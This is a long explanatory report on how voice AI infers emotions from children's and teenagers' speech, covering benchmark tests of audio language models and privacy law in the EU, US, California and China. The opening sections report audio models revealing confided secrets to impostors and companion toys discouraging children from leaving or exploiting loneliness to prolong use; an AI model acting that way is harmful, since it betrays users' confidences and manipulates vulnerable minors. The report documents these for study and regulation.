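A voice companion is an app people talk to for company or advice. It may collect more personal information than a toy or a classroom tool, because a teenager might use it alone, late at night, to discuss things that nobody else knows. Models that process sound directly can detect the teenager's tone as well as their words, but that isn't evidence that any company stores each user's mood.

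The clearest privacy tests of such models check whether they keep one person's secrets from others. VoxSafeBench, the set of tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues that also asked models to guess speakers' income and health, includes conversations in which one person confides a secret and either that person or an impostor later asks for it. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, still revealed the secret to impostors about 36 per cent of the time in English. A teenager's brother could therefore learn a secret the teenager had told a smart speaker in the kitchen. The software can protect this kind of privacy only by analysing voices more closely, so that it can tell them apart.

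In another test, a speaker asks about a sensitive subject, such as pregnancy or a family conflict, while other people talk in the background. Gemini-3-Pro warned the speaker or held back in 94 per cent of cases. GPT-4o-Audio did so in 8 per cent and otherwise almost always just answered.

Critics fear that a voice companion will detect loneliness and use it to prolong the conversation, perhaps just before a free allowance runs out. The toy tests make this easier to imagine because they found products that discouraged children from leaving and also charged for more time. They don't show that a voice companion has done this to a teenager, or that one has used the sound of a voice to decide when to do it.

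### When a system ignores the voice

Software that ignores how a speaker sounds avoids many of these objections, but it will also answer a child as if the child were an adult. VoxSafeBench tests this with requests that are harmless from an adult, such as how to use a power drill, using the same words in an adult's and a child's synthetic voice. A good response to the child's voice acknowledges that the speaker is a child and suggests involving an adult.

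In a second task, a speaker asks in an angry voice about dangerous tools, such as a freshly sharpened knife, and the model should first try to calm the speaker. Before each request, the researchers reminded the model that the right answer might depend on the speaker, the tone or the background, without saying which.

The researchers measured the share of responses that named the cue and then gave a warning or declined. They also asked the models directly whether the voice was a child's and what emotion it expressed.

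| Model | Recognised the child when asked | Adapted to the child | Recognised the anger when asked | Adapted to the anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 58% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 90% | 0.5% | 44% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning version | 92% | 19% | 48% | 1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 87% | 49% | 32% | 20% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 83% | 40% | 64% | 16% |

Qwen3-Omni could identify the child nine times in ten but almost never acted on it. When the researchers stated in text that the speaker was a child, Gemini-3-Pro's score rose from 40 to 85 per cent, so it could mostly respond appropriately to a child but failed to connect that response with the sound of the voice. Stating that the speaker was angry raised its score only from 16 to 32 per cent, which suggests that the model often didn't treat anger as a reason to calm the speaker down.

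It is fair to ask whether a system should respond to irritation in a speaker's voice. Someone irritated by a blunt knife may only want to know how to hold it once it is sharpened, and would find a lecture on staying calm annoying. The case for responding to a child's voice is much stronger, because a ten-year-old using a power drill is in danger whatever their mood.

The evidence has other limits. Wang, Liu and colleagues checked the anger task with recordings of adult volunteers and got similarly low scores, but didn't repeat the child-voice task with real children. All these models have successors, which may do better. The scoring also gives no credit for tactful answers, so a model that told every user to get help with a drill, without mentioning age, would score zero even though it would keep children safer.

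### Responding, recording and profiling

The child-voice task requires software to use a cue, but not to remember it. The difference matters for the privacy objections.

| Use of the cue | What the software does when a child sounds upset | What exists the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Responding | Changes its answer, perhaps by suggesting that the child fetch an adult | Nothing, if it discards the cue |
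| Recording | Stores "upset" with the date and the account | A label that someone can look up |
| Profiling | Combines labels into a claim about the child | "Often anxious in the evening" |

A careful parent would want a model that adapts to a child's voice and refuses to guess a speaker's attributes, but none of the eight model variants did both well. GPT-4o-Audio was the only model that often refused, and it never adapted to a child's voice. Gemini-3-Pro adapted fairly often but seldom refused.

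If software responds to an emotional cue and then discards it, no label remains for a teacher, an advertiser or a hacker to find. This meets most of the objection about settings and all of the worry about records that outlast childhood, provided that the company really does discard the cue, which outsiders can seldom check. A spoken response can also reveal the inferred emotion, as when a device says "You sound upset" in front of the whole family.

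Deleting emotion data does not prevent manipulation. A companion app could detect that a teenager is lonely and ask them to stay another hour without storing any data. A rule against this has to limit what the software may do with an inferred mood, however briefly it holds the information.

Some protection also requires storage, because software that looks for two bad weeks has to keep something from each day. An alert to a parent, like the one Bondu sent, deliberately passes a child's words to a new listener. Danger to the child may justify both, but the justification has to cover the storage and the new listener as well as the inference. The homework app has no such justification. It could respond to an irritated tone with a shorter explanation without recording that the child sounded angry.

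## How the law treats children's voice recordings and inferred emotions

Whether a homework app may keep a label such as "angry, 61 per cent" depends on where the pupil lives, how old the pupil is and whether the school was involved in the recording. It also depends on how the law classifies the label. Privacy laws apply their strictest rules to a few categories of data, such as health and biometric data, and an inferred emotion doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

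### Personal data and special category data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person. The 15-year-old's recording is personal data if the app stores it under an account, and often even without one, because a voice can reveal who is speaking. The label "angry" is also personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam script are personal data about the candidate, because personal data includes opinions as well as facts. The same reasoning covers the label, even though a program produced it and it may be wrong. The 15-year-old can ask the app's operator for a copy of the label and, if it is wrong, for a correction.

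Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to special category data, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Emotion is not one of the special categories, which are health, genetics, ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life, sexual orientation, and biometric data that an organisation uses to identify someone.

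The GDPR defines biometric data narrowly, so analysing a voice may not involve any. The data must result from technical processing of someone's bodily or behavioural characteristics, and they must allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Article 9 covers such data only if the purpose is to identify the person. A voiceprint that logs a pupil in meets both conditions, while a set of 88 averages that the app uses to guess a mood probably meets neither.

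Inferring emotions from people's voices can break the GDPR even when the voice data is treated as ordinary personal data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a 2022 decision against Budapest Bank, which had used software to infer customers' and employees' emotions from their voices. Hungary's data protection authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data but still found that the bank had broken several of the GDPR's main rules, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The authority also wanted the bank to weigh its employees' interests separately because they were in a subordinate position, much as pupils are at school.

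An emotion label is most likely to count as special category data by revealing something about health. "Depressed" is a claim about mental health, and the Court of Justice has read the categories broadly. In 2022 it held that they include data that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A company therefore couldn't avoid Article 9 by showing that its depression score is unreliable.

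The law has not settled when an inferred mood counts as health data, since repeated sadness can be a symptom but a single sad evening is not. A broad reading would protect a pupil whom a company labels "sad" for two weeks, even if it never writes the word "depressed". Taken to its limit, though, that reading would also cover a receptionist's note that a caller sounded upset, and almost any remark about a person's mood would need the same justification as a medical record.

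### Voice data under the US children's privacy rule

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule, usually called COPPA after the 1998 law behind it, covers operators of commercial websites and apps who target children under 13 or know that they are collecting such a child's data. It does not protect children 13 or older. Operators generally need a parent's permission before they collect a child's personal information, which has included recordings of the child's voice since 2013.

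In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission proposed adding biometric identifiers, including "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data", to its children's privacy rule. Read literally, that phrase might have covered emotion labels that software derives from a voice. The final *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), published that April, omits the phrase because it might include data that can't currently identify and contact a specific person. The agency explained that it had only meant to cover templates, such as a numerical version of a fingerprint or face. The final definition covers biometric identifiers that "can be used" to recognise a person with full or partial automation, and its examples now include voiceprints.

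Several companies asked the agency to change "can be used" to "is used" in the definition of a biometric identifier. The agency refused, partly because the change would give companies more opportunity to collect sensitive data and keep it for later. So an app that stores learned vectors of a nine-year-old's voice may hold a biometric identifier if the vectors are good enough to recognise the child, even if the app never tries to identify anyone. Chhaglani's small experiment suggests that even vectors made for detecting sounds can help identify a speaker. A regulator would need better evidence, but a company can't assume that its vectors are anonymous.

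An emotion label could also count as personal information without being biometric. The rule covers information about a child that a company collects online from the child and combines with an identifier, such as an account. A consumer group asked the Federal Trade Commission to state that inferences count, and several companies asked it to confirm that they don't. The Commission kept the old wording and explained that an inference can't count if it comes from sources other than the child. That exclusion doesn't apply to a label such as "angry" that comes from the child's own voice, so a parent would have a decent argument that the label counts. The company could reply that it collected only a recording from the child and made the label itself.

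### Deleting the audio and limiting how long data stay

Under an exception in COPPA, a company can collect an audio file of a child's voice without parental permission if it collects no other personal information, uses the file only to respond to the child's specific request, does not disclose it to anyone and deletes it immediately afterwards. The company must still describe the practice in its online privacy notice.

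Suppose a nine-year-old asks the homework app how to spell "necessary". The exception applies if the app turns the question into text, answers it and deletes the audio. If the app also saves the label "frustrated" for a weekly report, it has used the recording for another purpose and needs permission. The case is harder if the app detects frustration, gives a gentler answer and keeps nothing, because one could argue that this is part of responding to the request. An app whose pupils log in under their own names may not qualify at all, because it collects more than audio.

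The agency considered and rejected a similar exception for biometric identifiers that a company deletes promptly. State attorneys general had argued that even data held briefly can be attacked or misused. A company therefore needs permission to make a child's voiceprint even if it deletes the voiceprint right away.

Since 22 April 2026, companies have had to comply with the amended rule's limits on keeping children's data. They may keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which they collected it, and must then delete it. They must also publish a retention policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the data and when they will delete it. The agency refused to let companies keep some data indefinitely, such as players' scores and purchases, as the video game maker Epic Games and others had wanted.

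However, the rule sets no maximum retention period. The agency accepts "improving the service" as a purpose if the company declares it, and lets a company keep data for a stated time after a child last uses an app if it has a business reason. A company could therefore promise to delete recordings two years after the last login and use them in the meantime to improve its app's speech recognition. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule Changes Include AI Training Consent Requirement* (2025) notes that the agency expects consent for using children's data in AI training, which gives parents some control over this use.

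The amendments also omit rules the agency had proposed for educational technology, including when a school could authorise data collection in a parent's place. The agency put these rules aside because the Department of Education planned to change its own privacy regulations. The agency still relies on older guidance.

### Illinois and the right to sue

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers people of any age, so it can protect a 15-year-old, who is too old for COPPA. It lists voiceprints as biometric identifiers. Before a private company collects a voiceprint, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release from the person or a legally authorised representative.

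The company must also destroy the identifier once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Miko promises to destroy biometric data within three years of a child's last use of its robot, which resembles the second limit. Under the Illinois law, Miko would have to delete the data sooner if it no longer needed them.

People can enforce the law themselves by suing. A court can award $1,000 against a company that was negligent and $5,000 against one that acted intentionally or recklessly. Since 2024, each person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same method. If the homework app's maker negligently made voiceprints of 1,000 pupils in Illinois without releases, it could owe $1 million. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a theme park had scanned a 14-year-old's thumb for a season pass without a written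 release from his mother. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that she could sue on his behalf without showing any further harm.

The law doesn't mention emotions, so a claim about emotion inference depends on whether the software made a voiceprint. An ordinary recording isn't a voiceprint. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a customer alleged that an automated drive-through had analysed features such as the pitch and volume of his voice and estimated facts such as his age and accent. A federal judge let the claim proceed without deciding whether the system had made a voiceprint. A company that infers moods from pitch and volume can expect the same argument.

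The table shows how the three laws probably treat what the homework app might hold about a pupil.

| Data held under the pupil's account | GDPR | COPPA, if the pupil is under 13 | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Personal data | Personal information | Outside the law by itself |
| Learned vectors | Personal data | Biometric identifier if they can recognise the child | Open to dispute |
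| Voiceprint used for login | Special category data | Biometric identifier | Biometric identifier |
| "Angry, 61 per cent" | Personal data, but seldom special category | Open to dispute | Outside the law |
| "Depressed" | Special category data | Open to dispute | Outside the law |

### The EU ban on inferring emotions in schools

The EU's AI Act regulates what people do with software, whatever category of data it uses. Article 5(1)(f) bans the sale and use of AI systems for inferring people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaches the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

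*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains each part of the ban and gives two reasons for it: workers and pupils have little power to object, and the science behind emotion inference is doubtful. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines date from 4 February 2025 and aren't binding, so a court could read the ban differently.

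**Inferring emotions.** The guidelines interpret emotion broadly, so a company can't avoid the ban by selling a detector of "angry attitudes". Replacing "angry" with "hostile" on the staff page wouldn't exempt the homework app either. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions because they are physical states. Software can also note that someone is whispering or has a raised voice, as long as it doesn't use this to infer a feeling. For example, "you spoke quietly" is acceptable, but "you sounded shy" isn't.

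The law is less clear when inferring emotions is not a product's main purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a program that transcribes meetings and can also infer emotions. Audio language models raise the same problem, since a school might buy one for pronunciation practice. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that the ability to infer emotions may be enough for the rule to apply to the seller. That would cover nearly every such model sold to schools, which seems broader than lawmakers intended. The teacher's position is simpler, because giving the model a pupil's recording and typing "Does she sound anxious?" is using AI to infer an emotion.

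The Forum also points out that the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system mentions intentions, while the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission's guidelines treat the two alike. As the Commission reads it, the ban would therefore cover a program that predicts from a pupil's voice that he is about to hit someone, but read literally, it might not.

**Biometric data.** The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, as the Act defines the term. This definition omits the GDPR's condition that the data allow unique identification, so it covers voice recordings even when the software can't identify the speaker. The Forum objects that recital 14 of the Act calls for reading the definition in light of the GDPR's. If a court did so, many emotion programs would fall outside the ban because they never identify anyone. The Commission's reading seems better, since a ban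 that exempted anonymous voice analysis would cover little of the software that worried lawmakers.

The ban covers only emotion inferred from biometric data, which leaves a large gap for text. A school may not analyse a pupil's tone, but it could transcribe the message, discard the sound and look for emotion in the text without breaking the rule. Tests by Dutta and colleagues showed that the transcript holds much of the same evidence. The text would still be subject to the GDPR, but not to an outright ban.

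**Education institutions.** The ban covers public and private institutions for pupils of any age, whether online or in person, and includes admissions tests. The guidelines describe an institution mainly as an officially accredited body that can award certificates. An exam system may track pupils' eyes to catch cheating, but must not infer whether they are anxious. Schools may use emotion recognition in role-play, for instance to train actors, if the results can't affect marks.

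Whether the ban applies to the homework app also depends on the institution's role. The app must not infer emotions from pupils' voices if the school requires them to use it, but the ban doesn't apply if the 15-year-old downloads it privately, even though the voice, the software and the label are the same.

A tool that measures the restlessness of a whole class may fall outside the ban as well. The guidelines exclude crowd control systems that analyse the general noise and mood of a place without inferring any individual's emotions. This exclusion is meant for places like football matches and airports, so applying it to a class of 30 requires a broad reading. There is a fair case for applying it to Augusma's proposal, which avoids tracking who speaks. There is no such case for a product that scores every pupil and displays the average, because it infers each pupil's emotion to calculate that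 average.

### The medical and safety exceptions

A school that wanted to screen pupils' voices for suicide risk would have to rely on one of the two exceptions, and the European Commission reads both narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. This exception can cover helping a pupil with autism to understand other people's feelings, but not monitoring general wellbeing. The Commission's guidelines list a system that detects depression in schools as an example of what remains illegal.

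The safety exception covers threats to life and health, so it seems more promising. But the school would have to show an explicit need, limit how long the system runs and how many people it covers, and consider whether something less intrusive would work. Routine screening of 1,000 pupils looks hard to defend under those conditions, particularly if most flags are false, as in the invented school.

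A questionnaire is less intrusive, so the school would have to explain what voice analysis adds. Its strongest argument is that voice analysis might find pupils who hide suicidal thoughts. The Tsinghua study didn't test that, so a school today would have little evidence to offer. A trial that did test it could change both the legal and the medical position.

Some parents will find the ban perverse because it stops schools from looking for signs that might help save a child. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover medical practitioners who use emotion recognition during an examination, or software that analyses emergency calls. A clinic could therefore use the same program with a teenager, and a professional there could ask questions straight away.

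### Emotion recognition outside schools and workplaces

Outside those two settings, the AI Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. High-risk systems face duties on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, though most don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. The law postponed the duties for standalone systems, including emotion recognition, by 16 months. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards body time to publish technical standards.

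| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in schools and workplaces | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for standalone systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The duty to inform people still applies from its original date. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that only one transparency duty, on marking synthetic content, was postponed. A family that uses a mood-sensing app at home today is therefore entitled to know about the mood sensing, but the rules on how well it has to work won't apply for another year.

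The guidelines state that the ban in Article 5(1)(f) of the Act doesn't cover companies that infer customers' emotions from voice messages to personalise advertisements. Two of the Act's other bans might apply. One concerns manipulation, and the other forbids exploiting a person's vulnerability, including one due to age, in a way that distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An advertisement for trainers shown to a sad 15-year-old would rarely meet that test. A companion app that detects a teenager's loneliness and keeps them awake until three every morning might meet it, if somebody could prove how the app worked. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from using profiling to target advertisements at users they know to be minors, but it doesn't cover every app.

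The AI Act doesn't apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, nor to most testing before a product goes on sale. It does apply to testing in real-world conditions, so a company can't avoid the Act by installing an unfinished product in a school and calling it an experiment. The GDPR applies even to research that the AI Act exempts.

### Talking toys in California

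California will ban toys that include a companion chatbot for four years. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It prohibits making these toys, selling them or holding them for sale until 1 January 2031. The text gives no starting date, so the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's usual rule. A release on the California State Senate's website says the pause will give lawmakers time to update the rules. LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026) records that the Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1.

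This law defines a toy as a physical product for play by children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Miko 3 would probably qualify, since it chats with children and its maker has advertised that it remembers their moods. The chatbot definition excludes video-game characters that talk only about the game, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

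The law doesn't mention voice recordings or emotion recognition. It would still allow a doll that scored a child's tone and reported the score to the manufacturer but held no conversation. It would also allow a companion app on a phone, because an app isn't a physical product. A family that already owns a talking robot can keep it, and the robot can continue recording.

### Companion apps in China

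China's rules come closest to addressing software that responds to a young person's feelings. They cover services offered to the public that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction, by voice or otherwise, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

Companies may not offer minors a virtual relative or partner. They need a guardian's consent to offer other emotional companions to users under 14. Each service must have a mode for minors with time limits, in which guardians can receive safety alerts and see a summary of use. A service may not try to foster emotional dependence or use psychological manipulation to steer users into unreasonable decisions. It must also stop when the user asks, without prolonging the conversation. A consumer group said the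 Miko robot shakes with disappointment when a child wants to leave, which would probably violate that last rule.

EU law forbids schools from looking for distress in pupils' voices, while China requires AI companion services to act on a user's distress. Under Article 13 of the Chinese measures, a company that notices extreme emotional swings in a user must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly shows signs of self-harm or suicide, the company must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or an emergency contact. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* describes this as mandatory detection of emotional distress. The rule doesn't require voice analysis, so a company could comply with software that analyses only the user's words.

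The two laws deal with different relationships, so they don't directly conflict. But the teenagers Danzo and colleagues interviewed wanted a say in which adult finds out, and the Chinese rule leaves little room for that. A 16-year-old who is afraid of a parent and knows the app will call that parent may not tell the app anything.

The measures also limit what companies can do with the conversations. Users must be able to copy and delete them, and a company may not pass them to others without clear consent or a legal basis. Using sensitive personal information from them to train a model normally requires separate consent. China's general privacy law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive, so a 12-year-old's mood is covered whether or not it counts as health data. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026)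 lists fines for serious breaches of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), rising to 200,000 yuan if a breach harms someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large company, and an order to shut the service down would do more damage.

Latham & Watkins list education among the excluded services, but the translated text excludes only services without continuing emotional interaction. A homework app that answers questions is exempt, but it might not be if it also acted as a friend and asked the pupil every evening how they were feeling.

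### What regulators have enforced

In the best-known case about children's voices, the US government sued Amazon in May 2023 over its voice assistant, Alexa. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings indefinitely by default, and that when parents asked it to delete them, it had failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. Amazon had said it kept recordings partly to improve speech recognition, and children's speech is valuable for that because it differs from adults'. The company denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million and to stop using recordings to improve its products after parents had asked it to delete them.

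A parent who deletes a recording probably assumes that the transcript and everything else made from it are deleted too, and emotion labels would be even easier to overlook than transcripts. In a 2022 case against Kurbo, a weight-loss app, the agency had gone further and required the company to destroy any algorithms built with illegally collected children's data.

Later cases have involved simpler failings. In September 2025, Disney agreed to pay $10 million over children's videos on YouTube that it had failed to label as such. The missing labels allowed viewers' data to be collected for targeted advertising. That month, the government also accused the robot toy maker Apitor of letting a Chinese company's software collect children's locations through Apitor's app without telling parents. The settlement included a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because Apitor couldn't pay.

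None of these cases concerned an inferred emotion. Regulators could see from the outside that Apitor's app collected locations, and parents could find out that transcripts remained. A mood label that a company never displays is much harder to discover. American law also forbids companies to deceive their customers, so the easiest case to bring may be one in which a company promises not to analyse emotions and an employee reveals that it does.

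### One language app in three settings

Suppose a language app asks a 15-year-old to order lunch in Spanish, listens to the answer and displays a nervousness score out of ten.

If a school in the EU requires the class to use the app, the score is illegal. Anxiousness counts as an emotion under the guidelines, the score comes from the sound of the voice, and improving pupils' Spanish doesn't fall under the ban's medical or safety exceptions. The ban has no exception for consent, so the score would be illegal even if every pupil and parent agreed to it. The school might argue that ordering an imaginary lunch is role-play, but the guidelines' examples are of people training to be actors or teachers, and even then the results couldn't count towards a mark. It would be safer to turn the score off and report only what the pupil did, such as "you paused nine times". In Illinois, the school could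 probably use the app as it is, as long as the company made no voiceprints.

At home, the same pupil may use the app with the score turned on. In the EU, the company must tell the pupil about the emotion recognition, have a lawful basis under the GDPR for each use of the data, and meet the high-risk duties from December 2027. If the app starts to display "possible anxiety disorder", the company is processing health data. In the United States, COPPA would apply only if the pupil were under 13. The parents of a nine-year-old, for example, could give or refuse permission, and the company would have to set a date for deleting the recordings.

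In the third setting, a university wants to know whether nervous pupils learn more slowly. If its researchers build their own program, record volunteers and analyse the scores in the laboratory, the AI Act's research exemption should cover the program. The GDPR and research ethics rules still apply to the recordings and scores. COPPA generally doesn't bind a non-profit university, although it can bind a company that supplies the app.

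The exemption becomes doubtful if the researchers use the commercial app in ordinary lessons, because its maker didn't develop it solely for research. If the teacher can also see the scores, the school is using emotion recognition on its pupils, even if this is called a study. The researchers could avoid much of this legal risk by recording the lessons with the app's scoring turned off, measuring nervousness later with their own program, and never showing the school individual results.

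## What valid consent requires when the speaker is a minor

Suppose the homework app shows the 15-year-old a box that reads "I agree to voice analysis to improve my experience". Tapping it is valid consent only if the pupil understands what the analysis involves, is competent to decide or has someone who may decide for them, can refuse without being worse off, agrees to a specific use, and can withdraw later. Privacy law and research ethics largely share these conditions, though they word them differently. Emotion inference makes each one hard to meet, even for adults.

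### Understanding what software might infer

Nobody can weigh the risk of an inference without knowing that software can make it, and even people with some training don't always know. *I'm not for sale* (2025) asked people who had all taken courses in data science and AI what location data can reveal. All of them knew it can show where someone works, but 6 per cent didn't think it could show where someone lives, and 10 per cent didn't think it could re-identify a person.

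Teenagers probably know less than adults about what a voice recording can reveal. *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (2025) suggests that many adolescents are unaware of the risks from inferred data, though this is the researchers' informed guess and the study did not measure it. The study did find that adolescents worried about keeping health information from their parents.

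A company's list of what the software might infer can become incomplete, because software improves after people have agreed, as it did after the Oregon pupils made their recordings. Adding "and anything else that future software can detect" would cover later inferences, but it wouldn't tell the pupil what they might be.

There are also limits to what a voice reveals. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) questions the belief that AI can infer almost any sensitive fact from almost any data. The tests in which audio language models guessed speakers' health no better than chance support that doubt. The company behind the homework app could therefore explain honestly and fairly briefly what the app does today. It picks one of four emotions, it is often wrong, and a teacher can or can't see the result. A 15-year-old can understand that, but nobody can explain what a stored recording will reveal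 in 2050, so the longer the company keeps the recording, the less the pupil knows about what they agreed to.

### How old someone has to be to decide

Researchers have tested minors' competence mainly with decisions about medical care and research. In *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015) describe their earlier study of 161 young patients. A structured interview scored whether each patient understood the information, saw how it applied to them, could reason about it and could state a choice. Children older than about 11.2 years were generally competent to decide about taking part in research, and those younger than about 9.6 were not. The data didn't confirm the theory that riskier or more complex decisions should require more competence.

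Other studies point to somewhat higher ages. The Australian Law Reform Commission's page *Research on capacity* describes an experiment in which Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell asked people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 to make imaginary medical decisions. The 14-year-olds were generally as competent as the adults. In *Capacity to Consent to Research Among Adolescent-Parent Dyads in Rakai, Uganda*, middle and late adolescents scored within 0.2 points of their parents, while early adolescents scored 3 points lower than theirs.

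*Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels* finds that people reason at an adult level from about 16 but reach psychosocial maturity, which includes self-control and resistance to peer pressure, only after 18. The study covered 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, according to *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*.

These ages conflict less than they seem to. The lowest come from interviews about a single, carefully explained decision, and the highest come from tests of general abilities. Hein and colleagues distinguish "cold" decisions, made calmly and with time to think, from "hot" ones, made under pressure or strong emotion. Joining a study is usually a cold decision, and so is choosing an app with a parent without time pressure. A pupil who taps "agree" to get an answer before a deadline is making a hot one.

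Emotion inference makes consent harder because a decision made calmly also covers many later moments when the speaker isn't calm. A pupil who agreed in September may send a message in March while furious, and that message will be the most relevant to the analysis. Being competent to consent in September doesn't help much unless the pupil can also switch the analysis off in March, before speaking.

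In English law, someone under 16 can consent to medical treatment if they fully understand what is proposed, which lawyers call Gillick competence. A company could check a minor's understanding with a short test. Loades, Willis and colleagues (2025), in *Consenting for themselves*, tried this with 15 people aged 13 to 15 in the UK. Their four multiple-choice questions about an online self-help study covered its purpose, what participants would do, how it could help and its risks.

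Seven of the 15 participants answered all four questions correctly, and only three of those seven could also explain all four points in their own words. The article concludes that most participants showed sufficient understanding, which these counts don't support. But some participants confused the self-help study with the interview they were giving about it, so the test may have underestimated their understanding.

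Such a test is also easy to pass by luck. With four options per question, a teenager who knows three answers and guesses the fourth passes one time in four. The researchers suggest allowing a second attempt, which would raise the chance to one in two if the teenager doesn't repeat the wrong answer. A useful question for the homework app would be whether the emotion label can be wrong, because a pupil who thinks it can't has misunderstood what they are agreeing to.

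Hein and colleagues point out that competence is partly a value judgement, since experts decide what score is good enough. They add that young people's values may still change, so a pupil who doesn't mind emotion labels at 15 may mind them as an adult.

### Refusing a teacher

If a teacher sets homework through an app that analyses pupils' voices, a pupil who refuses may have to ask for a different exercise, explain why and risk seeming difficult. According to the GDPR's recitals, consent is generally not a valid basis for using personal data when there is a clear imbalance of power. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority applied this principle to a school in Skellefteå that had used facial recognition to take attendance in a class of 22. The pupils' families had consented, but the authority held that the pupils' dependence on the school made the consent invalid and fined the municipality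 200,000 kronor.

Pupils also depend on their parents. *Ethical issues in vaccine trial participation by adolescents*, which draws on interviews about a vaccine trial in Tanzania, reports that one reason for following parents' wishes was that the girls lived in their parents' home. Dependence doesn't invalidate every choice a minor makes, since a teenager can validly agree to join a choir. It matters when refusing would have bad consequences for the minor.

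*Evaluating primary suicide prevention in adolescents with risk factors (ESPAIR)*, the plan for a trial, makes refusing easier by letting adolescents who decline to join the study stay for the workshop it offers. The homework app could likewise give pupils the same help with or without voice analysis. The teacher also shouldn't see who declined. If the staff page lists moods for 28 pupils in a class of 30, the teacher can work out which two refused, and an anxious teacher may wonder what they have to hide.

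### Agreeing to one use at a time

"Voice analysis to improve my experience" could mean speech recognition, emotion inference, making a voiceprint or all of these. The pupil may only want the app to turn speech into text. In its *Children's privacy code* (2026), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada expects companies to ask for opt-in consent to non-essential uses, with a separate choice for each optional feature. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025), the amended COPPA rule in the US similarly requires companies to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to others for purposes that aren't integral to the service, such as AI training.

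A specific consent request might read: "The app will judge the tone of each message to choose a shorter or longer explanation. It will not store the result or show it to anyone." An audio language model makes this promise harder to keep, because any employee with access to the recordings can ask the model a new question about them. The company would have to restrict what staff can ask, in addition to showing the pupil a specific request on the consent screen.

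A pupil who has to consent to ten uses separately will probably tap through all ten boxes. The best remedy is to ask for consent to fewer uses. If a company can't explain in two sentences why a homework app needs to know a pupil's mood, it probably shouldn't request consent for that use.

### Withdrawing from a trained model

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Suppose the pupil agrees in January, the company uses the pupil's messages to train its model in March, and the pupil withdraws in June. The company can delete the recordings, the transcripts, the voiceprint and the emotion labels. It can't as easily undo the training, because deleting a recording doesn't change the model's weights. Each recording changed the weights slightly, later recordings changed the same weights again, and no single weight holds the pupil's contribution.

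The sure way to remove the pupil's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without those messages, which would be very expensive to do for every withdrawal. A company that says "you can withdraw at any time" without mentioning the model has therefore promised something it can't deliver. The company could fairly reply that one pupil's messages barely affect a model trained on 100,000 speakers, and that the model can't usually reproduce them. The GDPR also doesn't make earlier processing unlawful when somebody withdraws. To make its promise accurate, the company could ask about training separately and explain that withdrawal will stop future training only, or it could leave minors' recordings out of training altogether.

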